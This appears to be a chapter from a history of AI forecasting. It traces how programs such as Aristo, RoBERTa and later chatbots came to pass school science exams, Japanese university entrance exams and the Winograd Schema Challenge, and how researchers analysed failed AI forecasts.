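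Random guessing would score 25%, and a plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart of Israel, reached 59.31%, and the next two entrants were about one point behind him.

Linhart collected study guides, quiz websites, open textbooks and Wikipedia, and searched them for text that matched the question and each option. He turned the search results into numerical clues and fed them to 15 learning programs. Each program built a series of small decision trees, with every new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. He then averaged the programs' outputs. He estimated that the search clues alone could reach 55%. The rest of his score came from features of the questions that had nothing to do with science, such as the length of the answers, whether they were numbers, and whether one of them was "none of the above".

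A score on a four-option test also flatters a machine that guesses. Suppose it knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its score is then

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

which gives k ≈ 0.46 for a score of 59.31%. The best program out of 170 did about as well as a pupil who knew the answers to fewer than half the questions and guessed the others.

A text search is enough when some page states the answer, such as the number of chromosomes in a human cell. It helps much less with a question that asks how city administrators can encourage people to save energy. The answer is to lower bus and subway fares, and a pupil reaches it by reasoning that some drivers will leave their cars at home if fares are cheaper. The other options include lower parking fees and cheaper gasoline, which share much of the same vocabulary but would have the opposite effect.

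All three prizewinners said that scoring 80% or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning and scientific knowledge. In an earlier version of the same account, Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016) announced plans for a $1 million contest to move programs beyond text search to drawing inferences from several facts at once. AI2's own system passed 80% three years later, and most of the improvement came from programs whose basic training was predicting missing words.

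### How Aristo answered a question

That system was Aristo, which AI2 had begun in 2014. It consisted of several independent programs, called solvers, which each scored the answer options in their own way, and Aristo combined the scores. In one eighth-grade question, pupils must choose what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts: they gain mass, contain less energy, move more rapidly or increase in volume. To see that they move more rapidly, a pupil needs one fact from science, that particles move faster at higher temperatures, and one from everyday life, that things melt when they get hotter.

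The retrieval solver sent the question to a search engine four times, each time with a different option attached, and chose the option whose best matching sentence scored highest. This works if some text describes the particles of melting iron, but less well if one page explains heat and motion and another explains melting, since neither page has all the words in the query.

A second solver ignored sentences and measured how strongly words go together. For two words or short phrases x and y, it calculated their pointwise mutual information:

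PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of finding x in a passage, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding both x and y. Suppose that "melted" occurs in one passage in 1,000 and "rapidly" in one in 500. If the two words were independent, they would occur together in one passage in 500,000. If they actually occur together in one in 100,000, the ratio is 5 and the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6. The solver averaged the PMI over all pairs of one term from the question and one from an option, and picked the option with the highest average. It could not determine whether melting makes particles speed up or slow down, since both statements would use the same words together.

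The reasoning solver came closer to the pupil's method. It used short facts that another program had extracted from text, such as "particles / move faster at / higher temperatures", and looked for a chain of facts connecting the question to an option. It chose which links to include by searching for the combination with the greatest total strength. In the iron question, "higher temperatures" could join the fact about particles to a fact about melting. The solver couldn't complete the chain if the extraction program had missed a fact it needed, or if it didn't recognise that "faster" and "more rapidly" mean the same.

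The last kind of solver used the language models BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained on much more text. For each option, the model received some retrieved sentences, the question and that option as one piece of text, and produced a single number s. The solver turned the four numbers into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)]

The team fine-tuned the models first on general reading comprehension exams and then on science questions. Any ability the models had to match "faster" with "more rapidly", or to connect melting with heat, came from training on text rather than from hand-written rules.

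### From 73.1% to 91.6%

AI2 tested Aristo every year on the same 119 questions from New York State's eighth-grade science exams and kept those questions out of the training material.

| Year | Score |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 36.4% |
| 2015 | 58.1% |
| 2016 | 63.1% |
| 2017 | 72.2% |
| 2018 | 73.1% |
| 2019 | 91.6% |

Better statistics and reasoning over extracted facts brought most of the gains up to 2017. By 2018 progress had almost stopped, with a gain of about one more correct answer. Anyone extrapolating from the last two scores would have expected Aristo to stay in the seventies for years. Fine-tuned language models then added 22 correct answers at once.

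With only 119 questions, chance matters. A score of 91.6% means 109 right answers, and its standard error is

√(0.916 × 0.084 ÷ 119) ≈ 0.025

Twice the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 87% to 97%. A formula that works better for scores near the top of the scale gives 85% to 95%. The test result doesn't establish that Aristo would get more than 90% on all questions of this type. For 2018, the first method gives 65% to 81%, which is below the 2019 range, so luck with the questions does not explain the jump.

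The score covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Nearly half of the exam consists of questions that have a diagram and require a written answer. Aristo's scores on other tests in the same format were 83.5% for the twelfth-grade exam and 64.3% for a collection of especially difficult questions from across the United States. Reddy counted this performance as meeting his textbook challenge.

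The team ran three checks on whether the high score was genuine. One tested for the flaw that had inflated BERT's result on short arguments, where words in the statements revealed the answer. The researchers retrained the RoBERTa solver on the answer options without the questions. It scored 38% across all the exams, which is better than guessing, so the options contain some clues, but these are far too weak to explain the 91.6% score.

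In another check, the team added four wrong options to each question, choosing ones that fooled Aristo, and retrained it on the longer questions. Its scores fell by about 10% on average. The last check used exams from 2017 to 2019, written after the project began. Aristo scored 93.3% on the eighth-grade exams, so it had not merely adapted to the older ones.

The researchers examined 30 of Aristo's mistakes and found that in 17 of them, its search had retrieved nothing that supported the right answer. One of the others was on a question about how long the Moon takes to go around the Earth, with options of 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. Aristo chose 365, even though it had retrieved several sentences that gave 27.3 days.

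### Exams written for people

Ernest Davis, who had also tried to evaluate Cyc, objected to testing machines with such exams. Examiners write questions that separate strong pupils from weak ones, so they leave out what every pupil can do. No science exam checks whether a 13-year-old can count three objects, keep track of what happened first, or notice that a described situation is impossible. These are the abilities a machine is most likely to lack. A high score implies that a pupil has them, because nobody gets that far in school without them, but it does not imply that a machine does.

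The Aristo team largely agreed. They called the exams a partial test of intelligence and did not claim that Aristo answered questions the way a person does. But they denied that Aristo was only matching sentences, and they tested it on several basic skills without training it on them.

| Skill | What Aristo had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pick the person who is not tall from a list of descriptions | 94% |
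| Two conditions | Pick the person who is both big and blue | 98% |
| Five conditions | The same, with five properties | 80% |
| Direction | Answer a question and its opposite, both correctly | 67% |
| Factuality | Judge from the wording whether an event really happened | 66.5% |
| Counting | Say how many objects someone is holding | 6% |

In the direction test, guessing would get both questions right only 25% of the time. On the question about city administrators, Aristo correctly chose lower bus and subway fares. When the researchers changed the options so that fares went up and gasoline became more expensive, it switched to the gasoline option, again correctly. Word association can't easily explain this, because almost all the words stayed the same.

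The counting result is the best evidence for Davis. Aristo did worse than guessing because it kept choosing "three", which was rarely correct. The researchers said that Aristo could do all of these tests almost perfectly after training on them. That suggests the method could produce these skills, but a pupil who passes eighth-grade science can count a football and a carton of milk without special training. Davis was right that the exam score was little evidence of other abilities. His objection does not reduce the improvement, though, since the questions were equally unsuited to machines in 2018, when Aristo got a quarter of them wrong.

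### The same exams in 2026

Language models soon raised scores in Japan too. In 2019 the telephone company NTT, which had worked on English for the Todai Robot, tried the written English paper from the real Center Test. The National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam* reports a score of 185 out of 200 and a deviation value of 64.1. Three years earlier, the project's program had scored 95 on a mock paper. Much of the difference came from a fine-tuned language model called XLNet, which scored 154 before NTT added its own techniques.

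One of those techniques dealt with questions that ask which sentence does not belong in a passage. There were few examples to train on, so the team made more by rearranging sentences in ordinary texts. The system's score on these questions rose from 6 out of 15 to 15 out of 15. It used a dictionary for pronunciation questions. The researchers still listed leaflets, charts and conversations as hard.

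By January 2026, a general chatbot could answer nearly all of the multiple-choice stage correctly. ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects when the company LifePrompt gave it that year's national entrance exam, the successor to the Center Test, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese.

LifePrompt then tested GPT 5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 on the University of Tokyo's own exams, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large cram school, marked the written answers (Asia News Network, *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score*, 2026). ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 in science and 452 in humanities. The best successful applicants scored 453 and 434, according to the Inquirer.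 ChatGPT also beat the top applicants to law and medicine at Kyoto University, and Tokyo Weekender reports that it got full marks in mathematics.

Azernews reports that the model received the exam papers as images, so it had to read the text and any figures itself. In 2016, people had to rewrite the physics questions before the Todai Robot could attempt them. According to AcademicJobs, another cram school, Toshin, tested three models on the University of Tokyo's 2026 papers with both text and images, and all three scored above 80%.

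The Todai Robot team had hoped to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam by March 2022. ChatGPT failed the university's exams in 2024, so the original target was too early, but only by a few years. Arai's later judgement that AI of the near future could not pass such an exam proved less accurate than that target. The models that eventually passed had learned from statistical patterns in large amounts of data, an approach she thought could not handle unfamiliar problems, and they were answering new questions written for that year's exam.

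Long essays remain the weak point, with ChatGPT scoring only about 25% on essay questions in subjects such as world history. Students averaged a similar 24% (14.5 points out of 60) on the 2016 mock paper in world history, which combined essays with short answers, though the two papers had different questions and different markers. Successful applicants presumably do better than the average student who sits a mock, so 25% may be a poor mark for someone who gets into the University of Tokyo, but it is not clearly worse than what most candidates would get.

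## The Winograd Schema Challenge, 2010 to 2020

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests everyday knowledge that school science exams leave out. Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2010, and Ernest Davis, who objected to testing machines with those exams, wrote most of its questions. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to in a short passage that an ordinary reader understands at once.

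Levesque intended the challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A program can do well in conversation by making jokes or changing the subject. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old named Eugene Goostman convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, attribute this to its skill at shallow talk. A program can't avoid a multiple-choice question by joking or changing the subject, and scoring the answers doesn't require an expert judge.

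### What counts as a valid schema

The standard example is the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big. Here "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Kocijan and colleagues list six conditions that such a pair has to meet:

- The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
- Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could stand for either.
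- On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
- A reader can't find the answer just by knowing which words can apply to which kinds of thing. Linguists call such limits selectional restrictions.
- Counting how often words occur together in text doesn't give the answer either.
- Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them so easily that they may not notice the ambiguity.

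The designers rejected a pair of sentences in which the women stopped taking the pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could answer correctly while ignoring the rest of the sentence. In another rejected pair, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast. The problem was that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and the designers could fix it by changing the racecar to a delivery truck.

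The test uses only one sentence from each pair, which the organisers pick at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the first noun, picks the trophy in both versions, so it is right about exactly one of them. Its chance of being right on the sentence it receives is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

A rule based only on word order, grammar or the frequency of the two nouns does no better than a coin toss, however elaborate it is. But a rule can do better if it uses the word that differs between the two versions of a sentence, as in "fast things are usually racecars". The designers had to choose their words carefully to keep such rules from working.

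This made schemas slow to write. Davis spent an hour a day on them for a month in the summer of 2010 and produced about three an hour. Many promising sentences had no usable partner. He hoped to use "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish", but people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than of foolish books. The standard collection eventually contained 285 sentences, and researchers usually report scores on the first 273.

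Some researchers complained that the set was so small that a system could easily score a little above 50% by luck. The designers replied that they only needed to tell a guesser from a person, and that a hundred questions are plenty for distinguishing 50% from 95%. This is a good answer for their purpose, but so few questions are less helpful for comparing two systems that score 71% and 73%, which is how many researchers later used the set.

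### What the designers expected

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the 2012 paper that presented the test in full, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described the test as "far beyond the current state of the art". They predicted that tricks relying on word order or other features of words would fail, because the changed words occur in similar contexts and yet the answer differs. For Winograd's sentence about the councilmen, they thought it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of the changed word could give the answer.

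They believed the most likely route to success was to write commonsense knowledge in a formal language and reason with it, as Lenat was doing. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But a few paragraphs later they added that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world and nothing like reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test.

Morgenstern and colleagues thought a winning system should be able to support planning, diagnosis and the understanding of stories, and that its technology could help Google Translate choose the right French pronoun. They did not forecast when such a system would arrive, but their plans suggest they did not expect it soon. They wanted to hold a contest every year or two, worried about writing enough new schemas for it, and prepared for the possibility that nobody would enter.

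Several colleagues warned them that programs might pass the test without any of these benefits. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He liked Winograd's sentence but considered it one type of example among thousands. He feared that a prize would attract engineers to this narrow problem while the general one remained just as daunting.

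In April 2011 Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Leora Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. The following year Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether passing the test would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that systems should also have to explain their answers. The designers decided against this because they saw no clear way to grade an explanation.

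These warnings had no dates either, so we can judge their content but not their timing.

### The 2016 contest

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in July 2016, at a large AI conference. Nuance, a speech-technology company, offered $25,000 to a system that scored at least 90% in two rounds and came close to human performance. Because good schemas were scarce, the organisers saved them for the second round. For the first, they adapted 60 ordinary pronoun questions from children's books and other published texts. No system did well enough to reach the second round, so the contest never used the schemas.

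Some of the first-round questions had more than two possible answers. In a sample from Commonsense Reasoning's *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, the narrator sends Dave across a yacht for a sweater and rests an arm on the rail, and then "suddenly it gave way". The options for "it" are the sweater, the yacht, the arm and the rail, so a random guess has a 25% chance of being right.

The organisers chose the 60 questions from a pool of 108. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, 74 of these had two options, 27 had three, 4 had four and 3 had five. Someone who guessed at random would expect to get

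74/2 + 27/3 + 4/4 + 3/5 = 47.6

right answers, or 44%. Ortiz gave the same percentage for the 60 questions in the contest. People averaged 91% on the whole pool and 97% on the selected questions, though the organisers had selected them partly because people agreed on the answers.

Four teams entered six systems. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz published two sets of results in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* because unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected one team's programs on a few questions.

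| Entry | Right answers in the contest | After correcting the files |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, system 2 | 29 (48%) | 35 (58%) |
| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 (45%) | 35 (58%) |
| Nicos Isaak | 29 (48%) | |
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 (47%) | 29 (48%) |
| Patrick Dhondt | 27 (45%) | |
| Denis Robert | 19 (32%) | |

The usual figure for the best score, 58%, is therefore a corrected one. To see how it compares with guessing, take a guesser who has a 44% chance on each question. On 60 questions the expected number of right answers is 26.4, with a standard deviation of

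√(60 × 0.44 × 0.56) ≈ 3.8

A score of 35 is a little more than two standard deviations above that, and a guesser would reach it only about 2% of the time. But this was the best score of six. If all six systems had been guessing independently, the chance that at least one reached 35 would be

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11

This figure is rough, because Liu's three systems were variations on one approach and their scores were not independent. Still, 58% is weak evidence of any ability. The best uncorrected score, 29, is even weaker evidence, since a guesser would do at least that well about three times in ten. Liu's team also tried its method on the 273 schema sentences, where guessing gives 50%, and got 52.8%, a score that guessing could easily produce.

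Most of the other entries relied on hand-written knowledge. Their builders had supplied the facts needed for the published examples, but the contest questions required different ones. In a later experiment, Arpit Sharma's reasoning program solved 240 of the 285 schema sentences when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background facts, but only 120 when other programs did that work. The logic was adequate, as it had been in the chemistry trial of Project Halo, but the program still needed people to interpret the text.

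A few weeks after the contest, Ortiz, an organiser who worked at Nuance, made the clearest dated forecast about the challenge. In IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, he said of the next contest, due in February 2018, "I don't think by the next one anybody is going to pass." He was right. The organisers cancelled that contest for lack of entrants, and the sponsor later withdrew, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. In mid-2018, the best published score on the 273 sentences was still below 65%. But Ortiz was looking only a year and a half ahead and gave no opinion about the period just after that, and a system passed 90% twenty-one months after the cancelled contest had been due.

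### How a language model answers

The system that passed 90% was a language model. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, had been the first to try language models on the challenge. They put each candidate in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the resulting texts. If the pronoun is word number k in a text of n words, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = P(w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c, wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ)

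and the program picks the candidate with the higher score. The words before the pronoun are the same for both candidates, so they don't affect the choice. This leaves two factors:

P(c | words before) × P(words after | words before, c)

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities for the trophy sentence. The figures are invented and assume that the words "is too" are equally likely after either noun.

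| Candidate | P(candidate) | P("small" next) | Product | P("big" next) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the trophy | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.0060 |
| the suitcase | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

For "small", the suitcase wins by 0.0020 to 0.0006. For "big", the trophy wins by 0.0060 to 0.0005.

Before the last word, the model in this example assigns the trophy twice the probability of the suitcase. This ratio is the same in both sentences, so only the probability of the last word can reverse it. To get both sentences right, the model must give "small" a much higher probability after "the suitcase is too" than after "the trophy is too" when the text is about one not fitting into the other. A model could learn this from many passages about things that don't fit into other things. It could also do well on a badly chosen schema just by learning that one of the nouns often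 appears with the changed word.

BERT, the Google model that had scored well on short arguments, predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Researchers therefore hide the pronoun and compare the probabilities that BERT gives to "trophy" and "suitcase" in its place.

### From 63.7% to 90.1%

Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*, trace how the scores rose. These are some of the main results on the 273 sentences, with GPT-3's from the same group's later history of the challenge:

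| Date | System | Extra training for pronouns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | None | 57.1% |
| June 2018 | 14 small language models combined | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Wikipedia passages and about 1,300 pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | BERT | Passages chosen with a database of everyday facts, and the same problems | 75.5% |
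| November 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, led the team that produced the BERT result of May 2019. The team needed far more training examples than anyone had written by hand, so they generated them automatically. They took Wikipedia passages in which a noun occurred twice, hid the later occurrence, and trained BERT to fill the gap with the right noun. They used 2.4 million of these passages, along with a set of easier pronoun problems that students had helped write.

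Kocijan's team at Oxford also found that the form of a question could hide a model's ability, so a failed test can mislead as well as a successful one. In 2018 a collection of benchmarks called GLUE included some previously unpublished schemas in a different format. For example, a program read the sentence about the councilmen and had to judge whether "The demonstrators feared violence" followed from it. Systems built on BERT did no better than a program that always gave the more common answer. When Kocijan's team turned the questions back into a choice between two nouns, their model scored 74.7%.

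WinoGrande, which made the final jump possible, is a set of about 44,000 problems. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI paid online workers to write them. Each writer received a random topic from a how-to website, so that the sentences would vary. Other workers then checked that people could answer the questions.

Sakaguchi's team filtered WinoGrande to make it a harder test as well as a training set. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to turn each problem into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on the numbers from random parts of the collection. If more than three quarters of the classifiers answered a problem correctly, it probably contained a superficial clue, and the team removed the most predictable of these problems. After repeated rounds, 12,282 problems remained.

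After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa answered 246 of the 273 original sentences correctly, or 90.1%, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. People had scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas in a separate study, so by the end of 2019 there was no clear difference between people and the best system on this set. Aristo's score on school science also rose sharply that year.

It is hard to tell how much of the jump came from fine-tuning, because Sakaguchi's team used both a better model and much better fine-tuning data than Kocijan did. Within a single model, fine-tuning on similar problems generally helped. But GPT-3 came within two points of the record the next year without any fine-tuning on pronoun problems. It was far larger, with more than a hundred billion parameters, and had been trained only to predict the next word. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have brought the result forward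 by some months, and larger models would probably have reached about the same level without it.

On the filtered WinoGrande problems, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, and people scored 94%. MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language* reported on the work at the time and concluded that machines "don’t really understand what they’re writing (or reading)". Most of the gap closed in little more than a year. T5 reached 84.6% in 2020, and a version with more fine-tuning passed 91% in 2021.

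### Problems with WinoGrande

The designers of the original challenge had a low opinion of the replacement. Kocijan and colleagues found problems in the filtered set that a program could solve by association. One describes a doctor who diagnosed Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and asks which of them had terrible nerves. Another contains its own answer, because it mentions a square tablecloth and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

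Filtering also damaged the collection because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. By the designers' count, 56% of the remaining problems had no partner. Without the partner, a rule about word order is no longer guaranteed to fail half the time.

Some of the sentences are hard for people too. In *Pragmatic constraints and pronoun reference disambiguation*, Davis (2022) discusses one in which Robert got up at nine, "while" Samuel got up at six, so "he" had more time before school. Samuel is the sensible answer, but Davis thinks English doesn't allow "he" to refer to Samuel here. He finds the sentence acceptable if "but" replaces "while". He relied on his own intuition and did not test it on other readers. The average human score of 94% suggests that most of the problems are clear, but a program that misses some of the remaining 6% may be reading English correctly.

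### How much of the score came from clues

In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 original sentences, or 13.6%, could be solved by simple association. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the narrator has to get "it" repaired or removed. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof for "repaired" without working out what happened.

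Suppose that a system gets all 37 of these right and guesses the other 236. It will then score

(37 + 118) ÷ 273 ≈ 57%

The best rule-based system achieved this result in 2018, although that doesn't prove it worked this way. The evidence against Trinh and Le's early language models is more direct. They did well mainly on the associative sentences, and they often gave inconsistent answers when Trichelair's team swapped the two names in sentences where the swap should have reversed the answer.

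The later result is different. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 associative sentences right, it must also have solved

246 − 37 = 209

of the other 236, or 89%. The flaw that Trichelair's team identified is too small to account for that. There may be subtler associations that people would not notice, and Davis thinks that models succeed by using patterns of word association as "proxies" for knowledge. The patterns would have to be rich enough to give different answers for "big" and "small" in a sentence about a suitcase. The more a pattern depends on the whole situation, the harder it is to say how it differs from knowing something about suitcases.

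### Leakage and stricter scoring

A language model could also have learned some of the answers from the web pages it was trained on. The schemas had been on the web since about 2011, and authors had quoted the trophy sentence hundreds of times.

The unpublished schemas in GLUE are the best evidence against this explanation. RoBERTa scored 89.0% on them in June 2019, before WinoGrande appeared, and T5 later reached 94.5%, close to the human score of 96%. The test had only 145 examples, some without a partner sentence, and the models had been trained on a few hundred similar ones. But the models could not have memorised unpublished answers, so copying can explain only a small part of their success.

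In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues made a broader criticism, attributing the apparent progress to lax scoring, clues that remained in the sentences, and "knowledge and reasoning leakage from large training data". When they changed the task format, training and scoring to correct for these problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

A stricter scoring method gives credit only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right. Random guessing then scores 25% instead of 50%. A system that answers 90% of the single sentences correctly will solve between 80% and 90% of the pairs, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or the same ones. Scoring by pairs is a better measure because someone who understands why a trophy doesn't fit should be able to answer both versions. But it can't turn 90% into a poor result on its own, so the larger drops must come from the other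 changes, such as removing most of the practice material.

Whether it matters that a model practised on similar problems depends on what we want to know. If a model needs 40,000 pronoun problems before it can solve Winograd schemas, its general training has taught it less common sense than its score suggests. Kocijan and colleagues accept this criticism of fine-tuned models, but point out that it doesn't apply to models like GPT-3 that had no such practice. There is more reason to suspect that GPT-3's training data from the web included the test itself. The GLUE results make this less worrying for language models in general, but don't rule it out for GPT-3.

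Bar-Hillel and Lenat were wrong about statistics whether the program found its examples in Wikipedia or in WinoGrande. Levesque and colleagues made the same mistake in 2012 when they predicted that tricks based on the features of words would fail. In the 2020 review, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, wrote that the success of language models had proved this prediction wrong, at least for the original sentences.

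### What the designers concluded

By 2022 the test's designers had concluded that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as they had intended, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning (Kocijan et al.). Some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One limitation is that the sentences cover too little. Only one schema involves what a person knows about someone else's beliefs, and none raises an ethical question. In all of them the pronoun refers to something named in the text, but people also say things like "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where no earlier word names the staff. This limits what a high score can show, but it doesn't show that the models would fail on the missing topics, and the designers conceded that they might well succeed.

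Tests that ask for reasons gave better evidence. In 2022, models that answered the schemas correctly mostly could not pick the right explanation from a set of correct and incorrect ones written by researchers. Bennett adds in *Semantic Analysis of Winograd Schema No. 1* that BERT did badly with words such as "not", and that its answers could change when only the names in a sentence changed. A reader who understands a sentence shouldn't answer differently because its subject is called Susan instead of Joan.

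The expected benefit for translation had not arrived by then either. To put "The gardener used the shovel more than the rake because it was poorly made" into German, a program must work out that "it" is the rake, because the German words for the two tools have different genders. In 2021 Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich found that translation systems still handled such sentences badly. But they tested programs built for translation, so we can't infer from their results how the models that had solved the English schemas would have done with German.

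The designers' most general lesson was not to assume that machines must solve a problem the way people do. People seem to resolve the trophy sentence by thinking about sizes, so it was natural to suppose that a machine would need the same knowledge in a usable form. The designers now suspected that a model might connect small objects and large containers when deciding what a pronoun refers to, but be unable to use that connection for anything else, such as planning how to load a box.

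On this view, Hofstadter had been right that machines would pass the test without settling the question of understanding, and the designers said so. But he had expected engineers to build clever techniques for one narrow type of sentence, and the techniques that mattered most were general. Nobody designed BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-3 for pronouns, and the same kind of model also raised scores on science exams. Hovy's prediction was closer in one respect, since a graduate student did build the first system that the designers considered much better than chance. But Kocijan's 72.5% was still far below human performance, and only about two points above GPT-2's score without any special training.

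The designers suggested that future tests ask a system to read a long document and answer open questions in its own words, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They accepted that such tests would be harder to mark. The University of Tokyo's 2026 entrance exams come fairly close to the first suggestion, and human teachers gave ChatGPT higher marks on them than the best successful applicants received. A model whose knowledge helped it only with pronouns could not have done that. However, the rhyme-scheme failures that Mancoridis and colleagues reported in 2025 still support the narrower worry that a machine's abilities may fit together differently from a person's.

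## How researchers explained the failed forecasts, 1985 to 2021

Most explanations of the failed forecasts are older than the language models that passed the science exams and solved the Winograd schemas. That success is a fair test of the explanations, because researchers could not have shaped them to fit it. A full explanation has to account for why machines could not read or use common sense by the dates set for the 1990s, and why they passed tests of these abilities within a few years once large language models existed.

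Before asking why forecasters kept making the same mistake, though, we need to know whether they did.

### Do experts always forecast too early?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 forecasts by people they classed as experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by non-experts. This seemed to support the saying that AI is always about twenty years away. A date that far ahead makes a forecaster's work look important but comes too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them during their career.

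They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make the same forecasts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had used recorded how people had arrived at their dates, for example from a model or from "expert authority", rather than who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. AI Impacts, the research project on the future of AI that published Grace's article, had sorted the forecasters into four groups by what they worked on, and Armstrong calculated new figures for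 each group. In these figures, AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The forecasts still cluster around twenty years, but mostly because of AGI researchers and futurists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* points out that some of them may have chosen their work because they already expected AI soon. Even after the correction, the forecasts often lay fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong.

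Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the 15 that had already failed, because the failed forecasts looked about as far ahead as the whole group. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30, and that AI had not arrived by the end of 2010. By then, all three ten-year forecasts had failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts therefore have shorter horizons on average than the whole group, even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failed forecasts and the whole group have similar horizons, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

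### Who is in the collection

AI Impacts also removed duplicates and unsuitable entries from the collection and added some missing forecasts, which left 65. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that most of these came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5 of them, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s made 18, and 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012:

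(5 + 18 + 23) ÷ 65 ≈ 71%

The collection is also small, with only 65 predictions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an estimate that about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018. Muehlhauser advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the 65. He also found that people often exaggerate the famous early forecasts, including Simon's and Minsky's.

A collection of past forecasts can't show that experts always forecast too early. Until a machine reaches human level, a forecast of when one will can be proven too early but not too late. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical authors who write books about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a later search finds the early dates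 and misses the late ones. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were later by very roughly a decade or less.

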